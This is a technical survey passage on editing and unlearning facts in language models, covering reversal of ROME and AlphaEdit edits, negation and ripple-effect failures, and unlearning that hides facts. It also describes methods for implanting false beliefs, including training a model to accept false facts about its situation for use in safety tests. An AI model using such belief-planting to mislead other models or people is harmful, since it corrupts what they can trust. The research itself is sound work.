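Xie and colleagues built the test from cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already gone back to the old answer, so these figures do not show how often edits fail in general. AlphaEdit's 72.5% means that it failed on most of the cases where at least one of those three methods had failed. Randomly chosen edits might fail much less often.

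The added text also always contains the old answer, so a model could copy "California" from the prompt without retrieving anything about the bridge from its weights. An experimenter could check for this by putting "Nevada" in the added text instead. If the model then answered "Nevada" about as often, the return of "California" would be poor evidence that the old fact had survived.

To find the cause, the researchers used activation patching, copying vectors from runs with the added text into runs without it. Copying early-layer vectors from the subject's last token made the new answer less probable. Copying later-layer vectors from the prompt's last token made the old answer more probable than the new one. Logit lens readings suggested that a few late attention layers were adding the old answer, while feed-forward layers lowered its probability.

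Switching off the attention heads that most clearly wrote the old answer had a moderate effect. In Llama edited with ROME, the old answer's probability fell from 57% to 36%, and the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. The old answer was still more likely on average, so these heads are only part of the cause. Within each head's output matrix, the team also found a small set of directions that the lens decoded as the old answer. Removing the most important tenth of these directions lowered the old answer's probability from 61% to 49%.

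Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads contain the original knowledge. But heads that copy words from the prompt would give the same readings. At the subject's last token, the old answer ranked below the new one throughout the early layers, even with the added text. If the text had revived the stored fact, we might expect the old answer to recover there first. The experiment also doesn't rule out that the old answer came from late heads that store facts themselves.

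### Finding an edit in the largest singular values

Other researchers have tried to undo edits by changing the weights, without putting the old answer in the prompt. One approach uses singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of outer products:

$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$$

The vectors $u_i$ have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and the same is true of the vectors $v_i$. The singular value $\sigma_i$ therefore gives the size of each component. If the outer product that ROME adds is large compared with the existing components, the largest component of the new matrix will be almost the same as the edit.

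Suppose the original matrix is diagonal with entries 3, 2 and 1, and an edit adds 10 to the last entry, making it 11. Dropping the largest component leaves 3, 2 and 0, which removes the edit along with the original 1. If the edit adds only 1.5, the last entry becomes 2.5, and dropping the largest component deletes the 3 and leaves the edit in place. We would have to drop the two largest components to remove the edit.

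*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found both situations in real models. In GPT-2 XL, the largest component pointed in nearly the same direction as ROME's update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama-3-8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several large components.

The team then dropped the $k$ largest components and kept the rest:

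$$\tilde W = \sum_{i > k} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

This doesn't require the original weights or any information about the edit. The table shows results for 310 single edits with ROME, at the value of $k$ that worked best for each model. The last two columns give the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the altered model's.

| Model | $k$ | Next token matches the original | New answer remains | Divergence after edit | Divergence after reversal |
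|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% | 6.04 | 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% | 11.57 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% | 10.07 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% | 8.99 | 1.62 |

GPT-2 XL became almost indistinguishable from the original on these prompts, while Qwen kept about a quarter of its edits. Reversed Llama models did about as well as the edited ones on six general language tasks.

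After an edit is reversed, a model can match the original model's next token without having recovered the old fact. For example, GPT-2 XL originally continued "Last Comic Standing was released on" with "DVD in the US on". An edit changed the answer to MTV, and reversing the edit brought back the original continuation. This shows that the edit was gone, but not whether the model knows which network showed the programme.

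Edits by other methods were harder to reverse. For MEMIT, the share of next tokens that matched the original model's reached 55% in Qwen and 75% in Mistral-7B. AlphaEdit's changes were much less visible in the largest components, so Youssef and colleagues had to remove 475 of these components from each edited matrix in GPT-2 XL and 2,162 in Llama. The match then reached 81% in GPT-2 XL and 64% in Llama. For example, AlphaEdit had changed the location of the Autonomous University of Madrid to Sweden, and after the reversal Llama again placed it in "the city of Madrid".

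The same strong mark makes many edits detectable. Youssef and colleagues trained one layer of each model to name the new object from the edited matrix alone, without the editing prompt. It named the correct object for 91–99% of ROME edits, and for at least 87% when the test used relations absent from training. For AlphaEdit, it succeeded on less than 3% of edits.

Dropping a matrix's largest components also made a model's output vary more if the matrix had been edited. As the number of dropped components, $k$, went from 0 to 15, GPT-J produced an average of 2.5 different continuations of a random Wikipedia text with edited weights and 1.4 with unedited ones. The gap was smaller for Llama (1.8 and 1.4).

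### Undoing some edits and keeping others

Dropping whole components removes every edit that depends on them, including corrections someone may want to keep. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a finer method, which changes individual entries within the largest components. The method multiplies each entry of $u_i$ and $v_i$ by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, then rescales each vector to its former length.

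Training sets the gates so that the model's predictions for the chosen facts match those of a reference model made by dropping the largest components entirely. A penalty discourages changes at tokens other than the subject's last one. Training does not use the other edits, so their survival is a fair test of whether the method can separate one edit from another.

In the main experiment, each model received 100 edits and the researchers tried to reverse 50 of them. On CounterFact, Llama-3-8B edited with ROME then agreed with the original model on 76% of the reversed facts, up from 28% before reversal, and with the edited model on 84% of the edits the researchers wanted to keep. Dropping the components altogether gave 79% on the reversed facts but only 31% on the others. The results were weaker for edits spread over several layers. After AlphaEdit, for example, the gated model scored 50% on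 the reversed facts and 57% on the rest.

The researchers trained the gates on paraphrases, so they also tested the gates on the original editing prompts. In Mistral-7B edited with ROME, the divergence from the original model on those prompts fell from 7.2 to 1.4. The gates' effect was therefore not limited to the paraphrases.

Someone using it has to know which facts to reverse, and the reference model only approximates the original. A simpler alternative is to use AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back towards the reference model's answers. Jiang and colleagues found that this preserved the other edits better than the gates did on CounterFact, but less well on zsRE.

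### One mask for many edits

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, tested whether different edits depend on the same weights. A mask $K$ is a table of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix $\hat W$. Multiplying the two entry by entry,

$$\hat W \odot K$$

keeps a weight where the mask has a one and sets it to zero elsewhere. If every edit depended on its own set of weights, a mask trained on some edits should fail on new ones.

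For ROME, the researchers trained one mask on 3,000 single edits from ten relations. Each edit had its own copy of the changed matrix, but they all shared the mask. Training favored a mask that made the old object more probable than the new one, kept the model's predictions close to the original's, and removed no more than about a tenth of the weights. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once and masked only the last of the edited layers.

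They then applied the masks to edits not used in training, 1,700 for ROME and 1,000 for MEMIT. The table shows how often the old answer was again more probable than the new one, and how often the top prediction matched the original model's.

| Model | ROME: old answer preferred | ROME: same top prediction | MEMIT: old answer preferred | MEMIT: same top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 82% | 77% | 74% | 78% |
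| Llama-3.2-3B | 79% | 72% | 78% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 66% | 70% | 60% |

Before masking, the edited models preferred the old answer in at most 7% of cases. On ten relations that the ROME masks weren't trained on, masking made GPT-2 XL prefer the old answer 77% of the time and Llama 59%. The masks contain no information about those facts, so whatever produced the old answers must still have been in the edited models.

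However, preferring the old answer to the new one is a weak test of reversal. In Llama-3.2-3B, the new answer had an average probability of only about 0.02% even after editing, so a successful reversal could mean only that one very improbable word had become more likely than another. The match with the original model's top prediction is better evidence, although, as with the singular values, that prediction is not always the fact.

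To explain why one mask works on so many edits, Holmov and colleagues measured how much each layer raised the answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, ROME made the edited layer's contribution 35 times larger, and later attention layers also contributed much more. The mask removed most of this increase. They call the increase "overattention" and argue that edits succeed because later attention layers focus on an exaggerated signal and no longer retrieve the old fact.

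Their measurements don't establish that attention itself changed. A head can add more to the new answer's score because it attends more strongly to the subject or because the vector it copies from there contains a stronger signal. The second effect would occur even if every attention weight stayed the same.

The mask also obstructs new edits. When the researchers kept it active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits depend on the masked weights. But ROME still succeeded more than a third of the time, and removing a tenth of any matrix might hinder an edit to it. Comparing with a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop is specific to these weights.

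### Surviving facts and reversible edits

The old answers could return because the old fact survives in weights that the edit never touched, or because the edit is simple enough to undo. An edit adds a matrix $\Delta$ to a weight matrix $W$, and subtracting $\Delta$ restores the original model exactly, wherever it stored the fact. A successful reversal therefore doesn't show that any copy of the old fact existed outside $W$.

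In both cases the edit only suppressed the fact, because methods that contain no information about the bridge can bring "California" back. If other layers also supply the answer, changing the edited matrix alone cannot remove the fact. If only that matrix supplies it, an edit that also destroyed the matrix's old contents might remove the fact.

The singular value experiments mainly support the view that edits are easy to undo. ROME's edits were easiest to reverse in GPT-2 XL, where a single component contained almost the whole update, and selective reversal shows that researchers can often separate individual edits too. AlphaEdit fits this view less well because its edits were not concentrated in this way. Dropping 475 of the 1,600 components from each edited matrix must also have removed much of what those matrices did before the edit. GPT-2 XL still predicted the same next token as the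 original model in 81% of cases, so other weights probably supplied many of those answers.

Holmov and colleagues argue that the old fact survives an edit. Part of their evidence is that feed-forward layers above the edit made similar contributions to the old and new answers. That could also happen if those layers raise the scores of all plausible answers, as Chughtai and colleagues found for countries in Pythia.

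Their pruning experiments are more convincing. They either set the largest weights in the edited matrix to zero or restored their values from before the edit. Setting about 40% of the weights to zero in GPT-2 XL, or 50% in Llama, made the old answer win in roughly 90% of cases, while restoring the old values worked much less well. If the old fact had depended mainly on those weights, restoring them should have been the better way to recover it. The old answer therefore probably had support elsewhere, though some of that support could have come from the unpruned weights in the same matrix.

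A more decisive test would replace the edited layer's entire feed-forward output with an average over many subjects. A ROME edit changes only that layer, so this replacement would make the edited and original models identical. Researchers could therefore test whether the old fact survives elsewhere before making any edit, by checking whether the original model can answer without that layer. They would need to rank "California" against all the other states, since it could beat Florida alone by luck. The redundant paths that Hochman and colleagues found suggest that the model could still recall many facts without the layer, though that study did not disable any weights.

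Researchers have already used planted facts to study unlearning, and such facts could also test the other explanation. If researchers planted a fact in a single feed-forward matrix and then edited that matrix with ROME, no other layer would hold a copy. A successful reversal would therefore have to come from what remained in the matrix. If reversal failed for the planted fact but worked for ordinary facts, most of the old answers recovered so far probably came from other layers.

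## Whether an edited fact behaves like a learned one

A fact that a model learns from many texts affects more than one answer. If the training data had placed the Golden Gate Bridge in Florida, the model would probably answer "no" when asked whether the bridge is in California and "Tallahassee" when asked for the capital of the bridge's state. An edit that changes only its target sentence could leave the model answering "Florida" when asked which state the bridge is in, but "Sacramento" when asked for the capital of that state.

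### What should follow from one changed fact

The edit directly implies that the bridge is not in California, because the bridge is in only one state. Answering the question about the capital takes two steps, because the edited fact gives the state and an unedited fact, (Florida, has the capital, Tallahassee), gives its capital. Researchers call the further changes that an edit should cause "ripple effects".

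When Zahedi and colleagues replaced the part of a city's vector that represented its state with the part for another state, Gemma usually answered with the other state's capital. An edit to one feed-forward layer might therefore also change the capital the model gives, if it put an ordinary representation of "Florida" into the bridge's vector. But ROME searches for any vector that makes "Florida" the next word after one kind of prompt, and the layers that look up capitals may not be able to use that vector.

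Some consequences of an edit are unclear even to a person. If an edit places the Golden Gate Bridge in Florida, either the bridge or San Francisco has moved, and the edit doesn't specify which. A fair test has to use consequences that hold in both cases.

Two benchmarks from 2023 made such tests common. Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits to check facts related to the edited one, and Zhong and colleagues built MQuAKE from questions that require several linked facts. Li and colleagues cite Cohen's work for the finding that editing a fact fails to update the facts that follow from it.

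In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) measured portability, the share of correct answers to questions that use another name for the subject, reverse the relation or require a further reasoning step. The table gives their results on zsRE for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to write out its reasoning. SCR, the last method, stores new facts outside the model and adds the relevant ones to the prompt without changing the weights.

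| Method | New answer, one edit | Portability, one edit | New answer, successive edits | Portability, successive edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.0% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 36.0% | 18.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 36.0% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0% | 8.9% | 46.0% | 7.6% |
| GRACE | 31.0% | 4.0% | 38.0% | 4.0% |
| SCR | 85.0% | 41.9% | 90.0% | 45.3% |

Even with the new fact in the prompt, the model failed more than half of the portability questions, so editing can't account for every failure. For both SCR and single ROME edits, portability was about half the success rate on the direct question. ROME's low portability may therefore come mostly from edits that also failed on the direct question. AlphaEdit, by contrast, gave the new answer more often than ROME but hardly improved portability over the unedited model.

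Ren and colleagues also found that an edited reasoning model could produce the right next word and then return to the outdated fact as it reasoned. A model that writes several paragraphs before answering has more chances to retrieve the old fact, or something that implies it.

### Negated and true-or-false questions

A simpler test is whether the model takes account of the word "not". In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited models to say that the mother language of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, is English. They then prompted the models with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". A model that had learned the new fact should not continue with "English".

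The test covered nine locate-then-edit methods, with 2,000 edits made in batches of 100. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced exactly the new object after each kind of prompt.

| Dataset | AlphaEdit, "is" | AlphaEdit, "is not" | MEMIT, "is" | MEMIT, "is not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 98.2% | 69.4% |
| zsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 96.7% | 60.0% |
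| WikiCounterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 77.5% | 6.2% |

The reverse experiment had a similar result. After AlphaEdit inserted negated statements from CounterFact, such as "is not English", the model completed the positive sentence with the negated object, in this case "English", 83% of the time.

The failure, giving the new object even after "is not", is widespread but depends heavily on the dataset. Liu and colleagues conclude that every method collapses on every dataset, but in the last row of the table, for WikiCounterfact, none of the nine methods made Llama give the new object in more than 8.2% of cases. They also describe wrong answers as usually more common on this dataset, but their figures show that they are less common.

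Word order helps explain the failure. These methods edit at the last token of the name, which comes before "is" or "is not", so the edit makes the same change in both cases. Only later computation can take the "not" into account, and if the edit pushes hard enough towards "English", the later layers may be unable to reverse it.

Liu and colleagues go further and compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a small change that preserves the input's meaning forces a chosen output. They argue that the editing objective doesn't require storing a fact, because a shortcut from the name to the new word would also meet it. This is plausible, but failures on negated prompts don't establish it. An unedited model might also complete "is not" with "French", because French is strongly associated with the name. Comparing how often the model fails on these prompts before and after editing would show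 how much of the failure comes from the edit.

They also prompted the models to label statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" true or false. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct edited with MEMIT, the direct prompt produced the new object for 93.4% of CounterFact edits, but the model labeled only 37.3% of the statements correctly. On zsRE the figures were 96.5% and 48.8%.

A shortcut to the word "English" wouldn't help a model with a true-or-false question, because the correct answer is "true". But if every statement asserts the edited fact, a model that answers "true" to anything scores 100%. One editing method, EMMET, scored 74.1% on MQuAKE's true-or-false questions although it produced the new object for only 38.2% of the direct prompts. Adding the old fact as a second statement, which the model should now label false, would distinguish a changed belief from a general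 tendency to agree.

### Answers that the model has to write itself

An edit may also be less successful on the direct question than its efficacy score suggests. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, attribute much of this gap to teacher forcing, the same token-by-token scoring that made locality hard to measure on zsRE. Teacher forcing replaces a wrong word in the model's answer with the right one before checking the next, whereas in ordinary use the model continues from its own mistake.

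Suppose a model has a 90% chance of predicting each token of a three-token answer, given the correct tokens before it. Scoring the tokens separately gives it 90%, but its chance of writing the whole answer correctly is $0.9^3$, or about 73%.

The usual scoring also cuts off the output once it is as long as the correct answer, which hides any errors that follow. Yang and colleagues instead put an instruction before the question, let the model write to a natural stopping point, and had another language model judge the result. They also built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets. They edited each model on the questions it had answered wrongly, so the edits corrected errors instead of inserting false facts.

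The table shows their results for single edits to Llama-3-8B. They used a revised version of ROME. WISE stores edits in a separate memory.

| Method | CounterFact, usual scoring | CounterFact, free answer | QAEdit, usual scoring | QAEdit, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 91.6% | 100.0% | 56.0% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 87.7% | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 99.8% | 88.2% | 96.7% | 64.9% |
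| GRACE | 100.0% | 0.8% | 99.9% | 1.8% |
| WISE | 80.7% | 21.2% | 91.0% | 12.1% |

The study's most prominent figure is an average success rate of 38.5% on QAEdit, compared with about 96% under the usual scoring. It comes from six methods applied to Llama-2-7b-chat, and GRACE and WISE lower the average, since the other four average 52%. According to Yang and colleagues, GRACE and WISE failed mainly because the models gave the correct answer and then added wrong information. So a score near zero doesn't mean the edit had no effect, although a user would still receive wrong information.

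Adding an instruction also affected GRACE much more than the other methods. With teacher forcing still in use, it lowered GRACE's score on Llama-3-8B from 99.8% to 41.2%, while the others lost no more than 7 percentage points. The extra text may have moved the vectors outside the radius of GRACE's stored keys.

### How repeated edits damage a model

Keeping a model's facts current would require edits to accumulate. When Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 edits in succession, the average success rate fell to about 10%. Ren and colleagues similarly found that ROME's scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell to nearly zero on every measure. After AlphaEdit had applied the edits in the whole zsRE dataset, the model gave the new answer to 69.5% of direct questions, but portability was 8.6%.

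Li and colleagues tested their own method, ALOE, against ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit after 839 successive CounterFact edits. On Llama-2-7B, MEMIT produced the new answer for 5.6% of the edits and AlphaEdit for 82.1%, while ROME lost almost all its efficacy. On Qwen3-8B, ROME had 97.9% efficacy, but its locality was no higher than 20%. AlphaEdit had a similar problem on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 98.2% efficacy and 32.5% locality. Li and colleagues used the published settings where their software supported them, but settings chosen for one model may work badly on another.

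Repeated edits can also damage abilities unrelated to the edited facts. In Ren's experiments with the DeepSeek model, ten ROME edits lowered average accuracy on math problems by 2.7 points, and 100 edits lowered it to almost zero. AlphaEdit caused very little loss even after 100 edits, which weakens the paper's general conclusion that editing weights consistently damages a model's core abilities.

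One explanation is the size of the changes. Liu and colleagues (2026) derived upper limits on how far the weights can grow during sequential editing. If MEMIT makes each edit without regard to earlier ones, every edit can add a change of similar size in the same direction, so the limit grows in proportion to the number of edits, $t$.

AlphaEdit also protects the keys of earlier edits. Each edit adds to the matrix that the method has to invert, so later changes become smaller, roughly in proportion to $1/t$. Adding them up gives

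$$\|W_t\| \leq \|W_0\| + \frac{C_r C_k}{\alpha}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{t}\right) \leq \|W_0\| + \frac{C_r C_k}{\alpha}\,(1 + \log t)$$

where $\|W\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. $C_k$ is the greatest length of a key, $C_r$ is the greatest gap between an old and a new value, and $\alpha$ is larger when the keys cover all directions well.

A method can hold the total change to the weights within a fixed limit if it keeps the original weights and adjusts each update so that the result equals the solution for all edits made at once. That solution is $\Delta_t = B_t A_t^{-1}$, where $B_t$ sums the requested changes and $A_t$ sums the outer products of the old and new keys. $B_t$ grows no faster than $t\,C_r C_k$, and $A_t$ grows at least as fast as $t\alpha$. The $t$ cancels, so the limit is $C_r C_k/\alpha$. After 10,000 edits, the limit for methods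 that only protect earlier keys is about ten times higher.

In tests by Liu and colleagues, who made one edit at a time, MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the model's general language ability also fell sharply. Fang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit had high efficacy after 2,000 edits, but they made the edits in batches of 100 and so changed the weights only 20 times, which may account for much of the difference.

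Their own version of MEMIT, which matches the all-at-once solution, lasted much longer. In Qwen3-8B, its success rate fell only from 98.8% after 1,000 CounterFact edits to 91.3% after 10,000, and accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. But throughout, it gave the new answer to only about half of the paraphrased prompts, so keeping the weights stable prevented collapse but did not make the edits behave like learned facts.

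These are worst-case limits, and they assume that keys and requested changes stay bounded in size. Near collapse, however, the weights grew explosively. Liu and colleagues point out that keys and requested changes can grow with the weights, which can raise the limits.

Ren and colleagues offer a second explanation, based on where a change falls. They collect a layer's internal vectors for $n$ inputs and use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the vectors vary. Along direction $u_k$, the typical size of the signal is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. If an edit moves a vector by $c_k$ in that direction, the relative change is

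$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

If the signal is typically 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another, an edit that adds 0.1 to both changes the first by 1% and the second by 1,000%. Such differences exist in real models; in layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is more than 100 million times the smallest. If successive edits change the signal in the same weak direction, their effects add up.

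The formula shows that weak directions change a lot in relative terms, but not that the model uses them. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and look for a link between these changes and performance. In models edited with MEMIT, larger relative changes went with lower success on the edited facts (a rank correlation of −0.96). The correlation was −0.86 for ROME, and −0.20 and not statistically significant for AlphaEdit. Both the distortion and the damage increase as edits accumulate, so a strong correlation could arise even if one didn't cause the other. A better test would be to restore only the weak directions in a damaged model and check whether its abilities return.

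### Teaching a false fact through documents

Synthetic document finetuning teaches a model a new fact in much the same way as it learned the old ones, by training it on many texts that treat the fact as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. This description can settle questions that a single triple leaves open, such as whether the bridge or the city moved. A language model then planned, wrote and revised different kinds of documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to mention the new fact in answers to unrelated questions.

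They compared this method with AlphaEdit and with prompting. For prompting, they used the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts written by a model. They tested 24 false facts of differing plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, while others changed the outcome of a recent event. "Subtle" facts were technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. "Egregious" facts, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

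The researchers define "belief depth" as how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining, and they measured it in three ways. The first was generality, or whether the model applies the fact in tasks that don't mention it. For the false claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A model that had learned the claim should use the higher temperature. Prompting and document training produced answers that fitted the implanted facts, although the model often failed to apply egregious facts in practical tasks. AlphaEdit usually failed to produce such answers.

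The second measure was robustness. The researchers told the model that it had been trained on something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the implanted fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Models often stopped asserting facts supplied by prompting, but continued to assert most of those implanted by document training. Some defended the implanted facts with details from the synthetic documents. In Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning made little difference.

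For the third measure, the researchers trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to the implanted facts. After both prompting and document training, the probes mostly classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false. Passing this test therefore does not show that a fact is deeply held, because a prompted fact could pass even though the model would soon abandon it in an argument.

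A stricter test trained probes to find any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and tested each probe on a subject it had not seen in training. The probes identified most of the false facts, but after document training they missed all five about events after the training cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. A probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the fact, because the probe may be detecting the style of the synthetic documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did.

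Document training worked least well on the egregious facts. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to find errors in a text, so it must still have held information about the real law. Even when a model kept asserting an implanted fact under questioning, it could retain the old one. In one example, Qwen acknowledged that 350°F was common advice for baking cakes but still recommended 450°F. By the definition of removal used here, a deeply implanted replacement may suppress the original fact without removing it.

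The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the researchers had to divide each detailed description into many single-sentence edits. Conflicts between those edits may explain some of its failures. The result is strong evidence that AlphaEdit implants complex accounts poorly, but weaker evidence about how well it edits one isolated triple.

### False facts supplied in the prompt

Document training needs a separate training run for each fact or set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this by training one model to accept whatever fact appears in a marked field of its prompt. They want to use such models in safety tests, where an experimenter may need a model to believe something false about its situation.

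Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with each fact stated in a marked field before its document. They then tested the model on facts it had never seen. A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact and did not cite the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

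On questions about causes and estimates, the model came close to models trained separately on each fact, except when the facts concerned events after the training cutoff. But it gave up its claims more often when a user objected twice. A second stage of training, which rewarded the model for using the fact without mentioning the prompt, improved the scores but made them harder to interpret, because the model could have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more than before.

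Sutradhar and Roger therefore used a refined version of the logit lens to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the model's internal vectors. These words appeared much more often in the original model when its prompt contained a false fact. In the trained model, they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones. This suggests that the trained model did not represent the facts as false, although the lens could have missed other internal signs of falsehood.

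The method does not overwrite the original fact. At the learning rate the researchers chose, without the marked field, the model was no more likely to accept the false facts than it was before training. At higher learning rates, it began to accept them even without the field.

Training that makes one false fact convincing can evidently affect what else a model accepts as real. Sutradhar and Roger also asked models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and a mineral the researchers had invented. Models trained on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling the difference, while the model trained to use the marked field kept most of this ability.

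### When a narrow correction is enough

A defender of weight editing could reply that these tests are too strict. If a company changes its phone number, a model needs to give the new number, but few other facts depend on it. Spreading a change also has risks, since some models brought up their implanted facts in unrelated answers. Ren and colleagues themselves say that weight editing may still work under carefully limited conditions.

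The reply is reasonable for facts with few consequences, and it addresses much of the criticism based on portability. It does not address the results of Yang and colleagues, who tested corrections to direct questions. On QAEdit, Llama-3-8B still gave wrong answers to roughly a third of the questions it had previously got wrong, even after single edits with ROME or MEMIT. The reply also does not justify a model naming the new object after "is not", since even a narrow correction should not lead the model to contradict that correction.

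Adding the new fact to the prompt may be a better choice than changing the model's weights for a narrow correction. SCR, which uses this approach, was far more accurate in Ren's tests than any method that changed the weights, but searching for the fact and processing a longer prompt slow down each answer. The comparison may not be fully independent, because the paper credits SCR to He and colleagues and its corresponding author is also named He.

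A narrow change is much less useful for removing a fact. If a model places the bridge in Florida but still names Sacramento as the capital of the bridge's state, anyone who asks for the capital can work out that the bridge is in California.

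## Whether unlearning removes facts or hides them

In unlearning, a developer trains a model further to make it worse at a forget set of unwanted text and, usually, to keep it good at a retain set of other text. Unlike knowledge editing, unlearning doesn't aim to give the model a new answer. The model can get worse at the unwanted text by losing the information or by no longer using it, and the common training objectives reward both.

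### What the objectives reward

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the model's loss on the forget set. Most versions also train on the retain set in the usual way, so the model minimises

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the retain set counts. The forget loss has no upper limit. Lowering the probability of "California" from 96% to 0.01% raises the loss on that word from 0.04 to 9.2. Lowering it again to 0.0001% adds another 4.6, although the model had already stopped giving the answer. Without a strong retain term, gradient ascent can go on changing the weights until the model no longer writes sensible text.

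Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down once the text has become improbable. It compares the model with a frozen copy from before unlearning. If $r$ is the probability of the unwanted text under the model divided by its probability under the copy, the loss is

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

Negative preference optimization uses the same gradient as gradient ascent, multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$, where $r$ is the text's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. This factor is 1 at the start, when $r = 1$. With $\beta = 1$, it falls to 0.02 by the time the text is a hundred times less probable than before. Training therefore nearly stops once the model is very unlikely to produce the text, whether the fact has been removed or only hidden.

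Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles internal vectors instead of lowering the probability of an answer. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, describe its two terms. The first pushes the output of one layer towards a fixed random vector $u$, scaled by $c$, whenever the model reads text from the forget set. The second keeps that layer's output close to the original model's on the retain set:

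$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \|h_\theta(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h_\theta(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}})\|^2$$

A model can satisfy both terms without changing the weights that hold the facts. It can learn to recognise the unwanted subject and overwrite the vector when that subject appears.

Refusal training makes a model more likely to respond to questions from the forget set with answers such as "I don't know". Some versions also penalise the original answer. This resembles the chat training that makes models decline questions they could answer, and the objective contains no term for removing the stored fact. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues found in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) that refusals can also reveal what the developer targeted when they occur only for unlearned subjects.

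Gradient ascent can reward hiding a fact more than erasing it. Suppose that some layers add 5 to the score of "California" after the bridge's name. If unlearning erases this contribution, the score falls by 5. If it leaves the contribution in place and trains a later layer to subtract 8, the score falls by 8, which gives a higher forget loss. Gradient ascent pushes the probability of "California" well below what it would be in a model that had never learned where the bridge is, since that model would still guess California fairly often.

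### Retraining on some facts to recover others

Deeb and Roger's *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* retrained models on some of the unlearned facts and tested them on others, to avoid reteaching the facts being tested.

They start from a strict definition. Consider whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after training, and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the fact if

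$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. In other words, someone who could read everything in the unlearned weights would still have to guess the year.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it using independent facts, where knowing some doesn't help the model infer the rest. They divide the facts into five groups of 157, unlearn all five, retrain the model on four and test it on the fifth. If accuracy on the fifth group recovers, the information must have remained in the weights, because the retraining data did not contain it.

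The researchers used Llama 3 8B and four sets of facts. One set gave the years of major events of the 20th century. Two came from existing multiple-choice tests, one of general knowledge and one of hazardous subjects, which they filtered or regrouped to reduce overlap. The last gave random birth years for invented people, which the model first learned through finetuning. They applied unlearning to plain statements of the facts but retrained and tested the model with multiple-choice questions.

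They tested gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Their main measure was

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

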